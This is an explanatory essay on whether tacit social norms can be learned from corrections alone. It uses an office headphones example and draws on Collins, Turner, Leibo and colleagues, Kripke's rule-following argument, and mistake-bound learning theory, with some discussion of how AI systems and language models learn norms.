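# Can Tacit Social Norms Be Learned from Corrections Alone?

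## What does learning a tacit norm from corrections alone mean?

Social norms are the informal rules by which groups sort behaviour into acceptable and unacceptable. Some deal with theft or broken promises, others with how close to stand to someone in conversation and how loudly to talk. Such a rule can work without anyone having written it down. *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2020) notes that people, especially children, pick up much of what they need to know about norms without anyone setting out to teach them. Newcomers do tend to get occasional corrections, such as a frown, a "not like that", or a conversation that stops when they sit down.

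How much a learner can get from such corrections is now a practical question for AI. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents can work out the hidden norm of a simulated community. It opens with the example of a new staff member at a care home, who has to learn where to walk without disturbing residents, when the television channel may be changed and how people line up for snacks. A care robot in the same building would have to learn the same things without a document that lists them.

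The running example is an open-plan office where nobody interrupts a colleague who is wearing headphones unless the matter is urgent. The handbook doesn't mention this norm, and the staff have never discussed it. On her first Monday, a newcomer named Ines taps Karl on the shoulder while he is wearing headphones and asks where the printer paper is.

### Norms, habits and preferences

A norm is a standard of acceptable behaviour that the members of a group hold one another to. Because they hold one another to it, a norm is more than a shared habit. Nearly everybody brushes their teeth in the morning, but they would do it whatever their neighbours did, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) uses this example to show that a shared pattern of behaviour need not be a norm. Cristina Bicchieri, a philosopher who works on norms, makes a similar point in *Diagnosing Norms*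 with umbrellas and winter coats. If everyone else in Ines's office drinks coffee at ten, but nobody minds when she has tea at eleven, the coffee is a habit rather than a norm.

The word "norm" often covers both what most people do and what people should do. *Norm Dynamics* (Gelfand, Gavrilets and Nunn, 2023), a review of research across the social sciences, finds that definitions differ by discipline but come back to beliefs about these two things. Only beliefs about what people should do give members something to hold one another to. According to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, in a passage quoted in Waluchow's *Lessons from Hart*, a social rule exists only where people take a "critical reflective attitude" to a pattern of behaviour. They criticise departures from it, including their own, demand conformity, and accept that such criticism and demands are justified. So Karl's irritation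 is a sign of a norm if the rest of the office, and in time Ines herself, would think it fair.

Norms are harder to tell apart from preferences than from habits, at least for the person being corrected. Karl may just hate interruptions, and his "No" would sound the same. The difference is whether others would back him, and whether they would object if he interrupted them. One correction from Karl can't settle that, but a bystander's remark ("leave him, he's got his headphones on") is some evidence that others would back him.

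A norm also doesn't have to match what the people who follow it privately want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on social norms distinguishes what a person believes people ought to do from what that person believes others think people ought to do, and suggests that often only the second belief affects behaviour. It also describes a survey in which every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple but guessed that only half of other landlords would be. An office's headphones norm could persist in a similar way if each member doesn't mind being interrupted but believes the others do.

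A tacit norm is one that members follow and enforce but have not stated, and may be unable to state fully. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, give the example of conversational distance. People who share a culture agree on who is standing too close but cannot state the rule. The headphones norm may also be hard to state fully, because the one sentence that seemed to capture it depends on the word "urgent". A client on the line is probably urgent and cake in the kitchen probably isn't. The staff would agree about most such cases but would struggle to write down how they tell them apart. So part of the norm is unstated by accident, and part may be impossible to state fully. The sociologist Harry Collins built this difference into a threefold division of tacit knowledge.

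### What the learner gets from a correction

A correction is a response that marks something the learner has just done as wrong, with or without showing what would have been right. "Sanction" is a broader term for any penalty or sign of disapproval that follows a violation, including gossip, exclusion and harsher treatment. A sanction is a correction when it falls on the learner. If Ines watches Karl snap at somebody else, she has seen a sanction and may learn a lot from it, but nobody has corrected her. Leibo and colleagues think such second-hand evidence matters a great deal. If someone tells a friend that the prime minister behaved inappropriately, the prime minister never hears of it and so isn't punished, but the friend learns more about what people expect of prime ministers.

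Demonstration, meaning behaviour by others that a learner can observe and copy, is another source of evidence. *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026), a study of pedestrians and vehicles, recovered unstated norms from regularities in how people behaved. According to Li and colleagues, compliant behaviour narrows down what the norm could be, while a sanction is direct evidence that the community treats a particular act as impermissible. Ines could watch colleagues walk past Karl's desk all morning, and what she saw would fit the norm, but it would also fit Karl being unpopular or nobody needing anything from him. She might also copy things that no norm requires, such as the way everyone hangs their jacket, which psychologists call over-imitation. And some norms leave few examples of compliance to watch. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull reported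 that starving hunters among the Ik, a people in Uganda, hunted alone so that nobody could expect them to share. An observer counting acts of sharing would have missed the sharing norm that explained why they hunted alone.

Corrections differ greatly in how much a learner can learn from them. Gillian Hadfield, Rakshit Trivedi and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, define normative competence as the ability to detect social sanctions, attribute them to specific behaviours and adjust future actions accordingly. These three steps are useful for seeing what each kind of correction leaves the learner to do.

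Suppose Karl says "No" and turns back to his screen. Ines easily recognizes this as a correction and knows roughly which act it was for, but she doesn't know which feature of the act was wrong. The norm might forbid interrupting Karl, interrupting anyone before ten, or interrupting anyone in headphones. It might instead forbid tapping people on the shoulder or asking about printer paper. Each of these is a candidate norm, a possible norm that still fits all the evidence she has.

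Now suppose Karl answers her question but frowns, or says nothing at all. Ines has to decide whether this was a correction. Karl may have a headache, or he may be frowning about the tap or about something she said in the meeting an hour earlier. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, point out that human groups typically enforce norms through signals such as silence, avoidance and withdrawn cooperation, which often don't explicitly indicate which rule the person broke. They reproduce this in an experiment with language models, where the other agents in a debate reply only "No response." when a newcomer breaks the hidden norm.

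A third Karl says "message me instead". Ines now knows one thing she could have done that would have been right. She can also rule out some explanations of her mistake, since the topic and the hour were evidently fine. But she doesn't learn that the headphones had anything to do with it, so she may well conclude that the office prefers messages to talking.

In the last version, Karl gives a reason with his correction: "When I have these on I'm trying to concentrate, so unless it really can't wait, leave it." Ines now knows most of the norm, including the exception, but she knows it because Karl told her. Wynn and colleagues keep stated norms out of their experiment because stating one would turn the task into following instructions. By the same reasoning, the bare "No", the frown or silence, and the "message me instead" count as corrections alone, but the correction with a reason does not,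 because it includes testimony about the norm.

Corrections can't be cleanly separated from rules and explanations. A remark about the act just done, or about what to do instead, counts as a correction, while a general rule or an explanation does not. But "not while I've got these on" is only a bare "No" with a few more words, and those words reveal the feature Ines had to find. People probably mix explanations into their corrections all the time without noticing, so learning from corrections alone may be a good deal rarer in offices than in laboratories.

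### Three readings of "alone"

How Ines interprets "No" also depends on her prior, meaning the assumptions, concepts and knowledge she has before the first correction. Two people can disagree about whether corrections are enough simply because they are imagining different priors.

On the strictest reading, "alone" means that the learner has no relevant prior and no evidence besides corrections. Leibo and colleagues attribute a similar view to much of cognitive science, which they say typically models people as under-socialised agents who learn mostly or entirely from direct interaction with their environment. But it is hard to imagine such a blank learner in the office. It would have no grounds for treating a tap on the shoulder and a spoken "excuse me" as the same kind of act, or for thinking that headphones might matter and socks might not. Without any such assumptions, it could not use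 Monday's correction to decide what to do on Tuesday.

On a looser reading, the learner is a capable outsider who has general abilities, such as memory, language and some sense that groups have norms, but whose only evidence about this particular norm is corrections. Ines would be in this position if she had never seen an open-plan office and had no chance to watch her colleagues. Hadfield (2025), in *Alignment is social*, a talk to AI researchers, claims that a person dropped into any human community at any time could work out what its norms are. But that person can watch everything, including how members punish one another, so even if the claim is right, it does not show that corrections alone are enough. Researchers who want to put AI systems in the outsider's position usually invent arbitrary norms, whose content serves no purpose of its own, so that the system is unlikely to have encountered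 them before.

On the most generous reading, the learner already knows a culture, directly or through its texts, before receiving corrections. Leibo and colleagues start here, modeling people as something like language models that hold a society's knowledge before they interact. For example, The Conversation's *Workers hate office noise* likens wearing headphones to closing the office door, and anyone who has absorbed that comparison knows part of the norm before Karl corrects them. But Schaerer (2026), in *Headphones at work help block distractions but could send the wrong signal*, warns that colleagues may think less of the person wearing them. An Ines who knows this culture therefore has at least two ideas about headphones, that they work like a closed door and that they are bad manners, and Karl's "No" helps her choose between them. One correction may be enough for that, but it doesn't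 account for everything she then knows.

Results for one of these learners do not apply to the others. If a language model needs only two corrections to behave well in a simulated office, that is evidence about steeped learners but almost none about blank ones.

### Four tests of having learned the norm

It remains to say what would count as success. Four tests, in rough order of difficulty:

1. The learner does not repeat the mistake that drew the correction.
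2. The learner applies the norm correctly to cases unlike those on which it was corrected, which is what "transfer" means.
3. The learner recognises when a breach is excusable.
4. The learner can judge other people's conduct by the norm.

The first two tests are common ground. Li and colleagues give their newcomer 200 steps to learn, then freeze its belief about the norm and place it in new situations, some of them in a floor plan it has never seen. They also build each trial so that the shortest route to the goal breaks the norm, so an agent heading straight for its goal cannot comply by luck. *The role of tacit knowing in adherence to social norms* (Aydogmus, Cagatay and colleagues, 2017) treats appropriate behaviour in novel situations as the mark of an experienced member of society, by analogy with the expert tennis player who no longer thinks about the racket. The fourth test follows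 from what a norm is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on normative cognition, once a person adopts a norm, it serves as both a guide to behaviour and a standard for evaluating it. The new care-home worker likewise has to enforce the local rules as well as follow them.

A learner can pass the first test and fail all the others. After Karl's "No", Ines never interrupts him again, and as far as Karl can tell she has learned. But she has concluded that Karl is prickly. On Wednesday she taps Amara, who is wearing earbuds, on the shoulder. On Friday Karl's largest client rings with an hour left to save a contract, and Ines doesn't interrupt him. The following week she sees nothing wrong when another newcomer interrupts Amara to talk about football, but thinks it rude when someone interrupts Karl to say that his son is in hospital. All these mistakes follow from one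 candidate norm, "don't interrupt Karl", which fitted the only correction she had when she adopted it.

If she had guessed instead that one never interrupts anyone in headphones, she would have handled Amara correctly but still failed with the client. She couldn't have inferred an exception for urgent matters from "No" alone. The more careful she becomes, the less she interrupts and the fewer chances she has to discover the exception that way, so someone would have to correct her for keeping quiet.

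The fourth test has a weak form, which asks only that Ines sort other people's conduct as the members would, and a strong form, which asks that she accept the standard. Waluchow stresses Hart's distinction between an external point of view, from which a sociologist can report that a rule exists, and the internal point of view of those who accept it. If Ines had only noticed that people in headphones snap when disturbed, she could predict very well who would get snapped at without thinking that anyone had done wrong. She would pass the weak form but fail the strong one. For AI systems, the weak form is the one an experimenter can score, and Hadfield adopts it, defining normative reasoning as reasoning to predict how a community will classify an act.

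None of the four tests requires the learner to state the norm. Members cannot state it themselves, so it would be unfair to require this of a newcomer, and psychologists do not agree that people store norms as sentences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry lists several alternatives, including models that guide skilled action, stored maps of where rewards lie, and a proposal that some norms exist only in recurring patterns of interaction and not in any individual's head. Li and colleagues require their newcomer to write down its belief about the norm and carry that written belief into the final trials. This works for norms that the experimenters could write down. A learner might follow the norms for conversational distance, or for what counts as urgent in Ines's office, and still have very little to write.

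## Can corrections stand in for growing up in a society?

People often follow a norm well but could write down very little about it. Michael Polanyi began *The Tacit Dimension* by observing that "we can know more than we can tell". His example was that most of us can pick out a friend's face among thousands of strangers without knowing how we do it. Thornton (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, points out that the slogan does not explain why we can't tell the rest. Perhaps every part of the knowledge can be put into words, though never all of it at once, in which case Ines's colleagues could in time tell her everything. Or perhaps some of it can't be put into words at all, in which case a correction would have to convey something that nobody can say.

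Ludwig Wittgenstein pointed out that even knowledge people have put into words can be hard to apply. A teacher writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and asks a pupil to go on in the same way. Nearly everyone writes 10, but the instruction doesn't settle what "the same way" is. Saying "add 2 each time" doesn't settle it either, since a pupil who writes 82, 822, 8222 has in a sense added a 2 each time. Saul Kripke later developed this into an argument that any set of past cases fits many rules. Collins concludes, "Rules can never contain all the rules for their own application." If the office tried to complete its headphones norm by defining "urgent", it would face the same question about the words in the definition.

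Collins thinks something beyond the words has to fill this gap, and he has called it both a shared form of life and tacit knowledge. Thornton thinks this misreads Wittgenstein, who went on to reject the idea that a teacher holds back an essential part for the pupil to guess: "Every explanation which I can give myself I give to him too." The fact that an explanation could be misunderstood doesn't mean anyone has misunderstood it. So if Karl says "not while I've got these on" and Ines simply understands, there need not be anything hidden that his words left out. That seems right about Ines. But Thornton also holds that a signpost means "turn left" only as part of a custom of using signposts, so on his reading too the learner already takes part in some customs. Whether corrections could build up those customs from nothing is a separate question.

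### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to two reviewers of his book on the subject, Collins classifies tacit knowledge by why it has stayed unstated. He describes relational tacit knowledge as tacit "for no deep reason". Someone is keeping a secret, or the people who know a thing don't realize that you don't. Suppose everyone in Ines's office leaves the small meeting room free on Thursday afternoons because the payroll clerk makes confidential calls there. Nobody has told Ines because nobody remembers having had to learn it. When she books the room, a single correction, "not on Thursdays", conveys nearly the whole norm. Corrections work well for this kind of knowledge, though telling her in advance would work better, and with corrections alone she will only hear about the norms she happens to break.

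Somatic tacit knowledge lies in what a body can do, such as balancing on a bicycle. A similar office norm might be keeping your voice down on the phone. Ines knows she should, but her voice rises when a call gets lively and she doesn't hear it happen. Karl raises an eyebrow when she is too loud, and over a few weeks she learns to keep it down. She needs many attempts with a response to each, and a patient colleague can provide those responses.

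According to Polanyi's formula for staying upright on a bicycle, the radius of the curve you steer should be proportionate to the square of your speed divided by your angle of imbalance. No human can ride by it, but a robot with fast enough reactions might, and Collins takes this as a reason to call the knowledge "not quite so tacit after all". Thornton objects that what a robot can do changes nothing about what the cyclist knows. The objection matters for learning because a wobbling cyclist can't use the formula but can learn a lot from the wobble. Collins ranks the kinds of tacit knowledge by how strongly they resist being made explicit, with somatic knowledge in the middle, but that ranking needn't match how well corrections can teach them.

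Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society. Riding a bicycle in traffic, for example, takes an understanding of what other road users expect as well as the ability to balance. In a passage quoted by the blog Knowledge Problem (2010), Collins says that individuals can only "borrow" such knowledge, as they do with language, since what a word means depends on how its speakers come to use it. Similarly, what counts as urgent in Ines's office depends on how the business currently makes its money and what people now expect messages to be useful for, and it will change without anyone announcing it. A correction gives her the group's judgement of one case on one day, which is more up to date than a handbook. But to keep up, she has to go on receiving corrections or living among the people who make the judgements.

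According to Collins, people could in principle make relational and somatic knowledge explicit, but not collective knowledge, "as far as we can foresee". He is describing present science, and allows that some genius may one day explain the social. He stresses that the three kinds usually occur together and feel the same to the learner. The phone norm is both somatic and collective, because following it requires controlling one's voice, and how loud is too loud depends on whether the rest of the office is working or opening champagne. Collins's own example is a martial artist who wins by hitting the opponent over the head with a baseball bat. This is effective, but anyone who belongs to the sport knows it isn't a right move. Ines can't tell from the eyebrow alone whether she lacks control of her voice or has misjudged how loud is acceptable.

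### Salutes, greetings and excusable breaches

Collins and the philosopher Martin Kusch drew a related distinction between mimeomorphic and polimorphic actions, which Collins and Thorne (2026) explain in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* with the examples of a salute and a greeting. A salute is mimeomorphic because anyone who repeats the movement has saluted again. Greeting someone is polimorphic, since the movements have to change with the social situation, and the same movement in another setting may come across as joking, hostile, mad or foreign.

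A drill sergeant can more or less teach the salute by correction alone, though knowing whom to salute is a separate skill. "Elbow higher" is about the movement, and once the movement is right, the recruit can repeat it on any parade ground. Greetings are harder to teach this way. Suppose Ines says a cheerful "Good morning, Karl!" when she arrives at work at nine, again when they meet at the printer, and again at eleven by the lifts. By the third time, Karl thinks she is making fun of him. If he winces, she can't tell from that what to change. The words were fine at nine, but a nod would have been right at the printer, and perhaps only a glance by the lifts. Correcting how she says the greeting wouldn't help, because the mistake was repeating it after they had already greeted each other that morning.

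Excusable breaches are in the same category as greetings. When Karl's client rings about the contract, it is considerate to tap Karl on the shoulder, because the call matters more to his interests than his unbroken concentration does. Ines received her first correction for the same gesture. Collins has argued since 1990 that human rule-following often involves rule-breaking. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, Collins (2024) recalls that older, hand-programmed AI failed conversational tests designed to expose its inability to do this. Its programmers had tried to describe social life from outside and write that description as rules.

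A correction can mark a failure to break a rule, as in "You should have got me!" Ines then has two corrections that require opposite movements, and she has to work out for herself which features of the two situations made the difference. She can probably do it, because she knows what contracts and clients are. A learner that had recorded only which movements drew disapproval would be left with contradictory instructions.

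### Upbringing first, corrections afterwards

Collins gives a developmental account of where that background comes from and uses it to explain what language models lack. He starts by claiming that human intelligence is a property of societies more than of individual brains. A person's fluency in a language depends on the society around them, much as a thermometer's reading depends on the liquid around it. Children learn first from their family, a small, closed, trusting group whose members talk face to face. The narrowness of this group helps because carers call a rattle a rattle every time, and a child whose carers called it a rattle one day and a dog the next would never learn to name anything. In what he calls speculation, Collins suggests that this consistency gives children the idea of a stable world and of truth, and that a sense of truth is the beginning of a moral sense. School and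 work later add more specialised groups.

A language model starts from text, which on Collins's timeline of human development corresponds to starting most of the way through secondary school. The text comes from every group that uses the internet, so opinions that a society treats as outlandish sit beside those that hold it together. Some opinions may appear more often than others, but nothing guarantees that their frequencies match the standing that the society gives them. Collins argues that a conscious learner would also form no stable world from the internet alone. He imagines a newborn who can miraculously read and whose whole introduction to the world is the internet. This thought experiment is his answer to readers who think the real trouble is a model's lack of consciousness.

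Developers found that models trained on the open internet were unfit for release, so they added human feedback as a last step, hiring people to rank the models' answers and label toxic passages. Collins calls this "retrospective socialisation", in which developers act as surrogate parents and add later the judgements that a family would have passed on at the start. He doesn't think such training can replace an upbringing, whatever it achieves in practice. In his view, a machine would have to be "brought up" in a typical family to make moral judgements as that family does.

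In a footnote, Collins concedes that people also learn from having others correct their mistakes, including ethical ones, but says they already have "the basic building blocks of truth and consistency" to support the corrections. This narrows the disagreement considerably. Ines grew up in a society, so Collins's argument allows that she could learn the office's norms from corrections. It counts against a machine doing the same only if text cannot supply the building blocks.

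That premise looks like the weakest one. Collins himself says language models are fluent because nearly everyone whose writing they absorb writes fluently. But nearly everyone also calls a rattle a rattle, and writes as though one should answer when spoken to. Where writers agree, text would seem to provide the same consistency as a nursery. It doesn't where they disagree or where nobody has written anything down, which is often the case with local tacit norms. Collins is also writing about a moral compass, which most norms don't require, since a person with no remorse about anything could still learn when to leave Karl alone.

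Collins thinks a machine might learn social norms if it were brought up in a family. It would have to understand speech and recognise objects about as well as a physically disabled child, and he thinks both are achievable. Researchers tried something similar with apes, including Washoe and Nim Chimpsky, with little success. Collins attributes this to the apes' brains and vocal anatomy, and thinks computers are more promising. He doesn't claim that the approach would work, but he can't see what else would.

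Adult experts also rely on knowledge that they pick up in small, closed groups. Collins and Thorne describe a 2014 study in which Collins sent a paper to a few physicists who work on gravitational waves. Its author, a physics professor, attacked the standard design of detector, in which light travels through evacuated tubes. One physicist said, "This man knows how to write a scientific paper," but they still declined to take it further. Collins compiled eight reasons from their answers and his own knowledge of the field. For example, they had never heard of the author or the journal, and the journal's contributors mostly cited each other. The style seemed off, and the paper looked like a typical cranky attack on relativity, of a kind that was out of date. Collins himself added the reason that their training had long since directed their attention elsewhere.

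Ignoring such papers is almost a norm of the field. A student who brought one to a group meeting might be corrected, but would more likely have already absorbed the norm from how people talk over lunch. Collins and Thorne point out that language models don't take part in those conversations. Here too, the experts can recognise when a breach is excusable. One physicist mentioned the risk of missing an unknown Einstein, and the field had given a hearing to Joe Weber's improbable claims about the sensitivity of his own type of detector.

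The case is good evidence that experts share this sort of knowledge in conversation, but weaker evidence that a learner can get it only that way. When Collins asked, the physicists put a lot of it into words. An obscure journal, a thin record and a closed circle of citations all leave traces in print, and Collins and Thorne concede that a model might "stumble on similar demarcation criteria" by reading. They reply that nobody could say where to set the threshold for too much self-citation, and admit that their own paper, with its many references to Collins, might exceed one. The obvious experiment would be to give the fringe paper to some language models, but Collins and Thorne instead questioned models about vaccines and puzzles.

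### Is there one thing to pass on?

Collins assumes that a group has a body of tacit knowledge which newcomers must come to share. The social theorist Stephen Turner denies this. In *Practice Then and Now* (2007), he restates an argument from his earlier book *The Social Theory of Practices*. He accepts that people need something tacit to communicate, but rejects the usual inference that they must therefore share the same framework. To give them the same one, a process would have to copy it from head to head without errors, and even explicit communication, where people can ask each other what they meant, is notoriously full of errors. On Turner's account, people instead go through an "imperfect training-like feedback process", which leaves each of them with their own habits but makes their behaviour outwardly similar.

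If Turner is right, growing up would itself be a long course of feedback that includes corrections, so corrections don't have to stand in for some more mysterious way of acquiring norms. He also thinks experience produces more diversity than formal training, because nobody designs everyday feedback to produce a uniform response. By that reasoning, an office that corrected newcomers systematically might end up with more uniform habits than one that let them pick things up.

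But Turner's view also implies that there is no shared norm to learn. One reviewer suggested that people might carry a small search engine for identifying the norms around them. Turner answered that it would return many matches, which would vary with how the search was framed, so each person would end up with an individual way of coping. Ines's headphone habit would then be one more variant alongside Karl's and Amara's, and it would count as correct as long as nobody complained.

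The philosopher Joseph Rouse argues that practices can't be reduced to habits, because a practice by its nature divides actions into correct and incorrect, and a description of what causes people to act leaves this out. If there were only habits, "Ines was wrong to tap Karl" would mean only that her habits differ from his. Turner might answer that Karl's colleagues also have habits of disapproving, and that being wrong consists only in meeting such disapproval. That may be enough for some accounts of norms, but not for those that, like Hart's, require members to accept the standard. Theodore Schatzki takes a position in between. He holds that members' actions hang together, or are orchestrated, without being completely shared. On that view, Ines has to fit in with the others rather than match them, and corrections seem well suited to teaching that.

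Turner (2014), in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of *Understanding the Tacit*, discusses Collins, including an idea called "Social Cartesianism", on which the individual merely shares what the collective knows. He also notes Collins's point that one thing can do the job of another without working the same way inside. A model could therefore handle the headphones norm perfectly without having learned it as Ines did. On a view like Turner's, Ines and Karl may also have learned it differently from each other.

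Like Turner, Leibo and colleagues do not assume a shared object copied from head to head, but they give culture a much larger role. In their theory of appropriateness, a person in effect asks, "What does someone like me do in a situation like this?", and the brain completes the pattern much as a language model continues a text. The theory treats sanctions as information, formally defining a sanction as something from other people that, once in the context, reverses which of two possible actions is more likely. Before Karl's "No", Ines is more likely to tap him than to send a message, so p(tap) > p(message). With the "No" in her memory, p(tap) < p(message). The theory uses no quantity of reward or punishment.

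Two details of the theory limit what corrections can do on their own. First, convention largely determines which behaviours express disapproval. Ostracism may be understood nearly everywhere, but a rude gesture is rude because the group treats it that way. A learner must therefore know some conventions before she can recognise a correction, which is similar to Collins's point about building blocks. Second, the theory places norms that resist verbal formulation in the brain's slowly changing connections, which correspond to a language model's weights and change through repetition, not argument. A single "No" leaves Ines with a memory that she has to recall at the right moment, and if it conflicts with an ingrained habit, she will tend to follow the habit. Someone who came from an office where a tap on the shoulder was friendly would presumably go on tapping for a while after she knew better.

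Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) argue in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* that text already provides much common sense. Safety researchers in 2016 worried about a cleaning robot that should throw away stray candy wrappers but keep stray phones, because they assumed a designer would have to specify every such piece of common sense. A language model has already learned from text that wrappers are less likely to belong to anyone. A designer can tell it to behave as a human janitor would and save corrections for what is specific to the building.

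In this theory, training on text plays the role that Collins gives to the family. Leibo and colleagues hold that most of a person's basic wiring forms in early childhood, while the first language is being learned, and they say that their approach has less to offer on how people first acquire culture. For the situations they study, they assume that a model trained on a large enough cultural corpus is a good proxy for the result of that process. Collins denies this. Leibo and colleagues also present it as a conjecture that newcomers to a population will adopt its norms.

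### Predictions that failed

Arguments that machines need a human way of life before they can do something have a poor record. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus predicted that no computer would beat a chess grandmaster, reasoning that grandmasters take in the board as a whole while programs can only search through possible moves. Programs won by searching a little further and getting better at estimating the strength of a position. Collins also made a prediction that failed. His book, reviewed by Baum (2020) in *Deep Learning and the Sociology of Human-Level Artificial Intelligence*, argued that deep learning, the technique behind today's models, could never master human language, and that an AI would have to take an active part in society to master it. As evidence, Collins included Google Translate's attempts at a sentence from cricket, "I field at short leg". The sentence was unchanged after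 translation into Hindi and back, but after translation into French and back it became "I plant with short leg". Baum thought the argument about deep learning was probably correct, but suspected that advanced AI would need relatively little interaction with people.

By 2024 Collins was calling the fluency of language models startlingly brilliant. This was a significant concession, because language was his standard example of collective tacit knowledge, and a machine had acquired a great deal of it from text, without a family or everyday conversation. He explains this by saying that language models come closer to real socialisation than any earlier AI did. If he is right, reading contributes more to socialisation than he used to think.

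An anonymous referee told Collins that the 2024 paper was out of date before it appeared, partly because a newer ChatGPT no longer invented titles for his books. Collins replied in print that one better answer might be luck, or the developers might have added a module that checks book titles against a list. If they had found a deeper solution, he very much wanted to know what it was, since it would teach us about socialisation as well as machines. He said Dreyfus's mistake about chess had been useful in that way, because it helped people see that the winning programs didn't play like humans. He concluded that outside critics should keep saying that machines will never do certain things without a particular ingredient, because everyone learns something when the critics turn out to be wrong.

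This is a reasonable defence of asking the question, but it gives less support to the conclusion. If every success is explained by saying either that the machine has been partly socialised or that somebody put the answer in by hand, it is hard to say what would count against the theory.

Collins and Thorne do at least predict that language models will deal differently with their version of the Monty Hall problem within a year or two of publication, because people will have written about it by then. In the original problem, a contestant picks one of three boxes, the host opens another to reveal a goat, and switching to the remaining box doubles the chance of winning the car. In April 2025, they told 20 models that the players were survivors of an apocalypse. All 20 recommended switching, and none took into account that a survivor might prefer the goat. The ten people whose answers they analysed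 all did, but they had discarded four other replies, two that gave no explanation and two that got stuck on the original puzzle, so the contrast is slightly less clear in the raw data.

But models that had become better at reasoning would do the same. One of Collins and Thorne's anecdotes already suggests this. In 2023, ChatGPT failed to notice that a contestant could see the car if the doors were made of glass. After it had learned to handle glass doors, Collins tried opaque ones with goats that had defecated on their way in, and it answered perfectly. He and Thorne say that how it did so remains a puzzle.

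### Which premises could be tested

A fairer version of the Monty Hall test would use new puzzles each time, written after a model's training ended and kept unpublished. If models improved on those too, human discussion of the answers couldn't explain the improvement. Arbitrary norms serve the same purpose in experiments on norm learning.

Collins's premise about upbringing is also testable, at least for machines. Researchers could train two models on equal amounts of language, one starting with the narrow, consistent talk of a few households and the other with the open internet, and then give both the same corrections. If he is right, the first should learn more from each correction. Collins and Thorne suggest using models for socialisation experiments that would be unethical to do on people. Testing the claim about spoken knowledge would require recordings of a research group's conversations.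 One model would get the transcripts and the group's published papers, and another would get only the papers. Both would then sort fringe papers from serious ones, and researchers would compare the results with the physicists' own verdicts.

Some of the dispute would remain after all this. Collins and Thorne decline to discuss whether a model that behaves like a socialised person really understands anything, and no score on a norm test would settle that question. Rouse's objection to Turner is also about what a norm is, so the two could accept the same data and still disagree.

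Turner's claim that members share only outward behaviour could be tested in an afternoon by asking Karl, Amara and the rest of the office, separately, about situations that have never come up. For example, may you interrupt someone whose headphones are on but obviously unplugged? What if it is their birthday and the candles on the cake are already lit? If the staff have come to share one body of knowledge, as Collins believes, their answers should mostly agree even here. If each person has a private set of habits that happened to be acceptable in ordinary cases, the answers should vary widely, and there would be no right answer to those questions for a newcomer to learn, however many corrections she got.

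## How many corrections does it take to single out a norm?

Suppose that Ines's colleagues do agree about headphones, so there is a right answer for her to find, that somebody corrects her at once whenever she breaks the norm, and that nobody ever corrects her by mistake. In real offices, people let many offences pass and punish some innocent acts, but in this ideal office we can count how many corrections she needs. She can also learn from silence, because if she interrupts someone and nobody objects, the interruption was fine.

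### Three corrections, many norms

Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) describes a hypothetical person who has never added numbers as large as 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic then asks how she knows that by "plus" she didn't always mean "quus", a function that matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5, so that every sum she has done fits both functions.

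Ines's corrections leave the same kind of gap. On Monday she tapped Karl on the shoulder, on Wednesday she tapped Amara, and on Thursday she leaned over to ask Tomasz where people go for lunch. All three were at their desks with headphones on, it was before noon each time, and each of them said "No". The norms below all fit these corrections, but they differ in what they allow her to do next week, when everyone will again be at their desks.

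| Don't interrupt... | Priya, in headphones, about lunch, 3 pm | Karl, no headphones, about lunch, 10 am | Karl, in headphones, client on the line, 4 pm |
|---|---|---|---|
| anyone in headphones, unless it's urgent | forbidden | allowed | allowed |
| anyone in headphones | forbidden | allowed | forbidden |
| anyone at their desk, unless it's urgent | forbidden | forbidden | allowed |
| anyone before noon | allowed | forbidden | allowed |
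| Karl, Amara or Tomasz | allowed | forbidden | forbidden |

A candidate norm in the style of "quus" also fits the corrections: don't interrupt people wearing headphones this week, and from Monday don't interrupt people who aren't wearing them. Ines would never think of this norm, but a learner without a prior has no reason to exclude it.

Such a learner has to consider every possible way of sorting situations into allowed and forbidden. For each candidate that fits the three corrections and forbids interrupting Priya, there is another that also fits them and differs only in allowing it. Exactly half of the remaining candidates therefore forbid the new act, and half allow it. Further corrections settle only the cases they cover, so the remaining candidates are always evenly split on the next new case.

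### Five mistakes for fifty candidates

Suppose that Ines's upbringing has narrowed the possibilities to 50 candidate norms, and that the true one is among them. Littlestone (1988), in *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound*, analysed learners in this position, who answer yes or no to each case and then find out whether they were right. The halving algorithm gives the answer that most of the remaining candidates give, then drops the candidates that got the case wrong.

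Each time the majority is wrong, the correction eliminates at least half of the remaining candidates. After one mistake Ines has at most 25 left, then 12, 6, 3 and 1, so she makes at most five mistakes. With N candidates the limit is log₂ N, the number of times N can be halved before one candidate remains. With a million candidates, she would make at most 19 mistakes.

This holds for any order of cases, even one that an adversary picks to trip her up. The mistakes can come at any time, and Ines might go months without one before she meets an unfamiliar situation. She may never narrow the list to a single norm, because two candidates that give the same answer in every case that arises in this office can both survive indefinitely. Halving also isn't always the best strategy. Littlestone constructs a list of nine candidates on which it can make three mistakes, while a learner that considers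 how many more mistakes each group of survivors could cause makes at most two.

### Nobody corrects needless caution

Littlestone's learner finds out after every case whether it was right, but Ines finds out only if she interrupts. When she stays at her desk, nobody tells her whether Karl would have been glad to talk. Say 30 of her 50 candidates forbid interrupting people who have just come back from lunch, and the true norm allows it. She follows the majority, keeps quiet, still has 50 candidates, and does the same the next day. The limit of five mistakes no longer holds, because she can repeat this mistake indefinitely.

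Learning theorists call this problem apple tasting, a model that Helmbold, Littlestone and Long analysed in 2000. In *Apple Tasting*, Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023) describe a learner who must taste or discard each apple in turn. Tasting a rotten apple and discarding a good one are both mistakes, but the learner never finds out whether a discarded apple was good. They point out that a spam filter is in the same position, because users rarely check the emails it has hidden.

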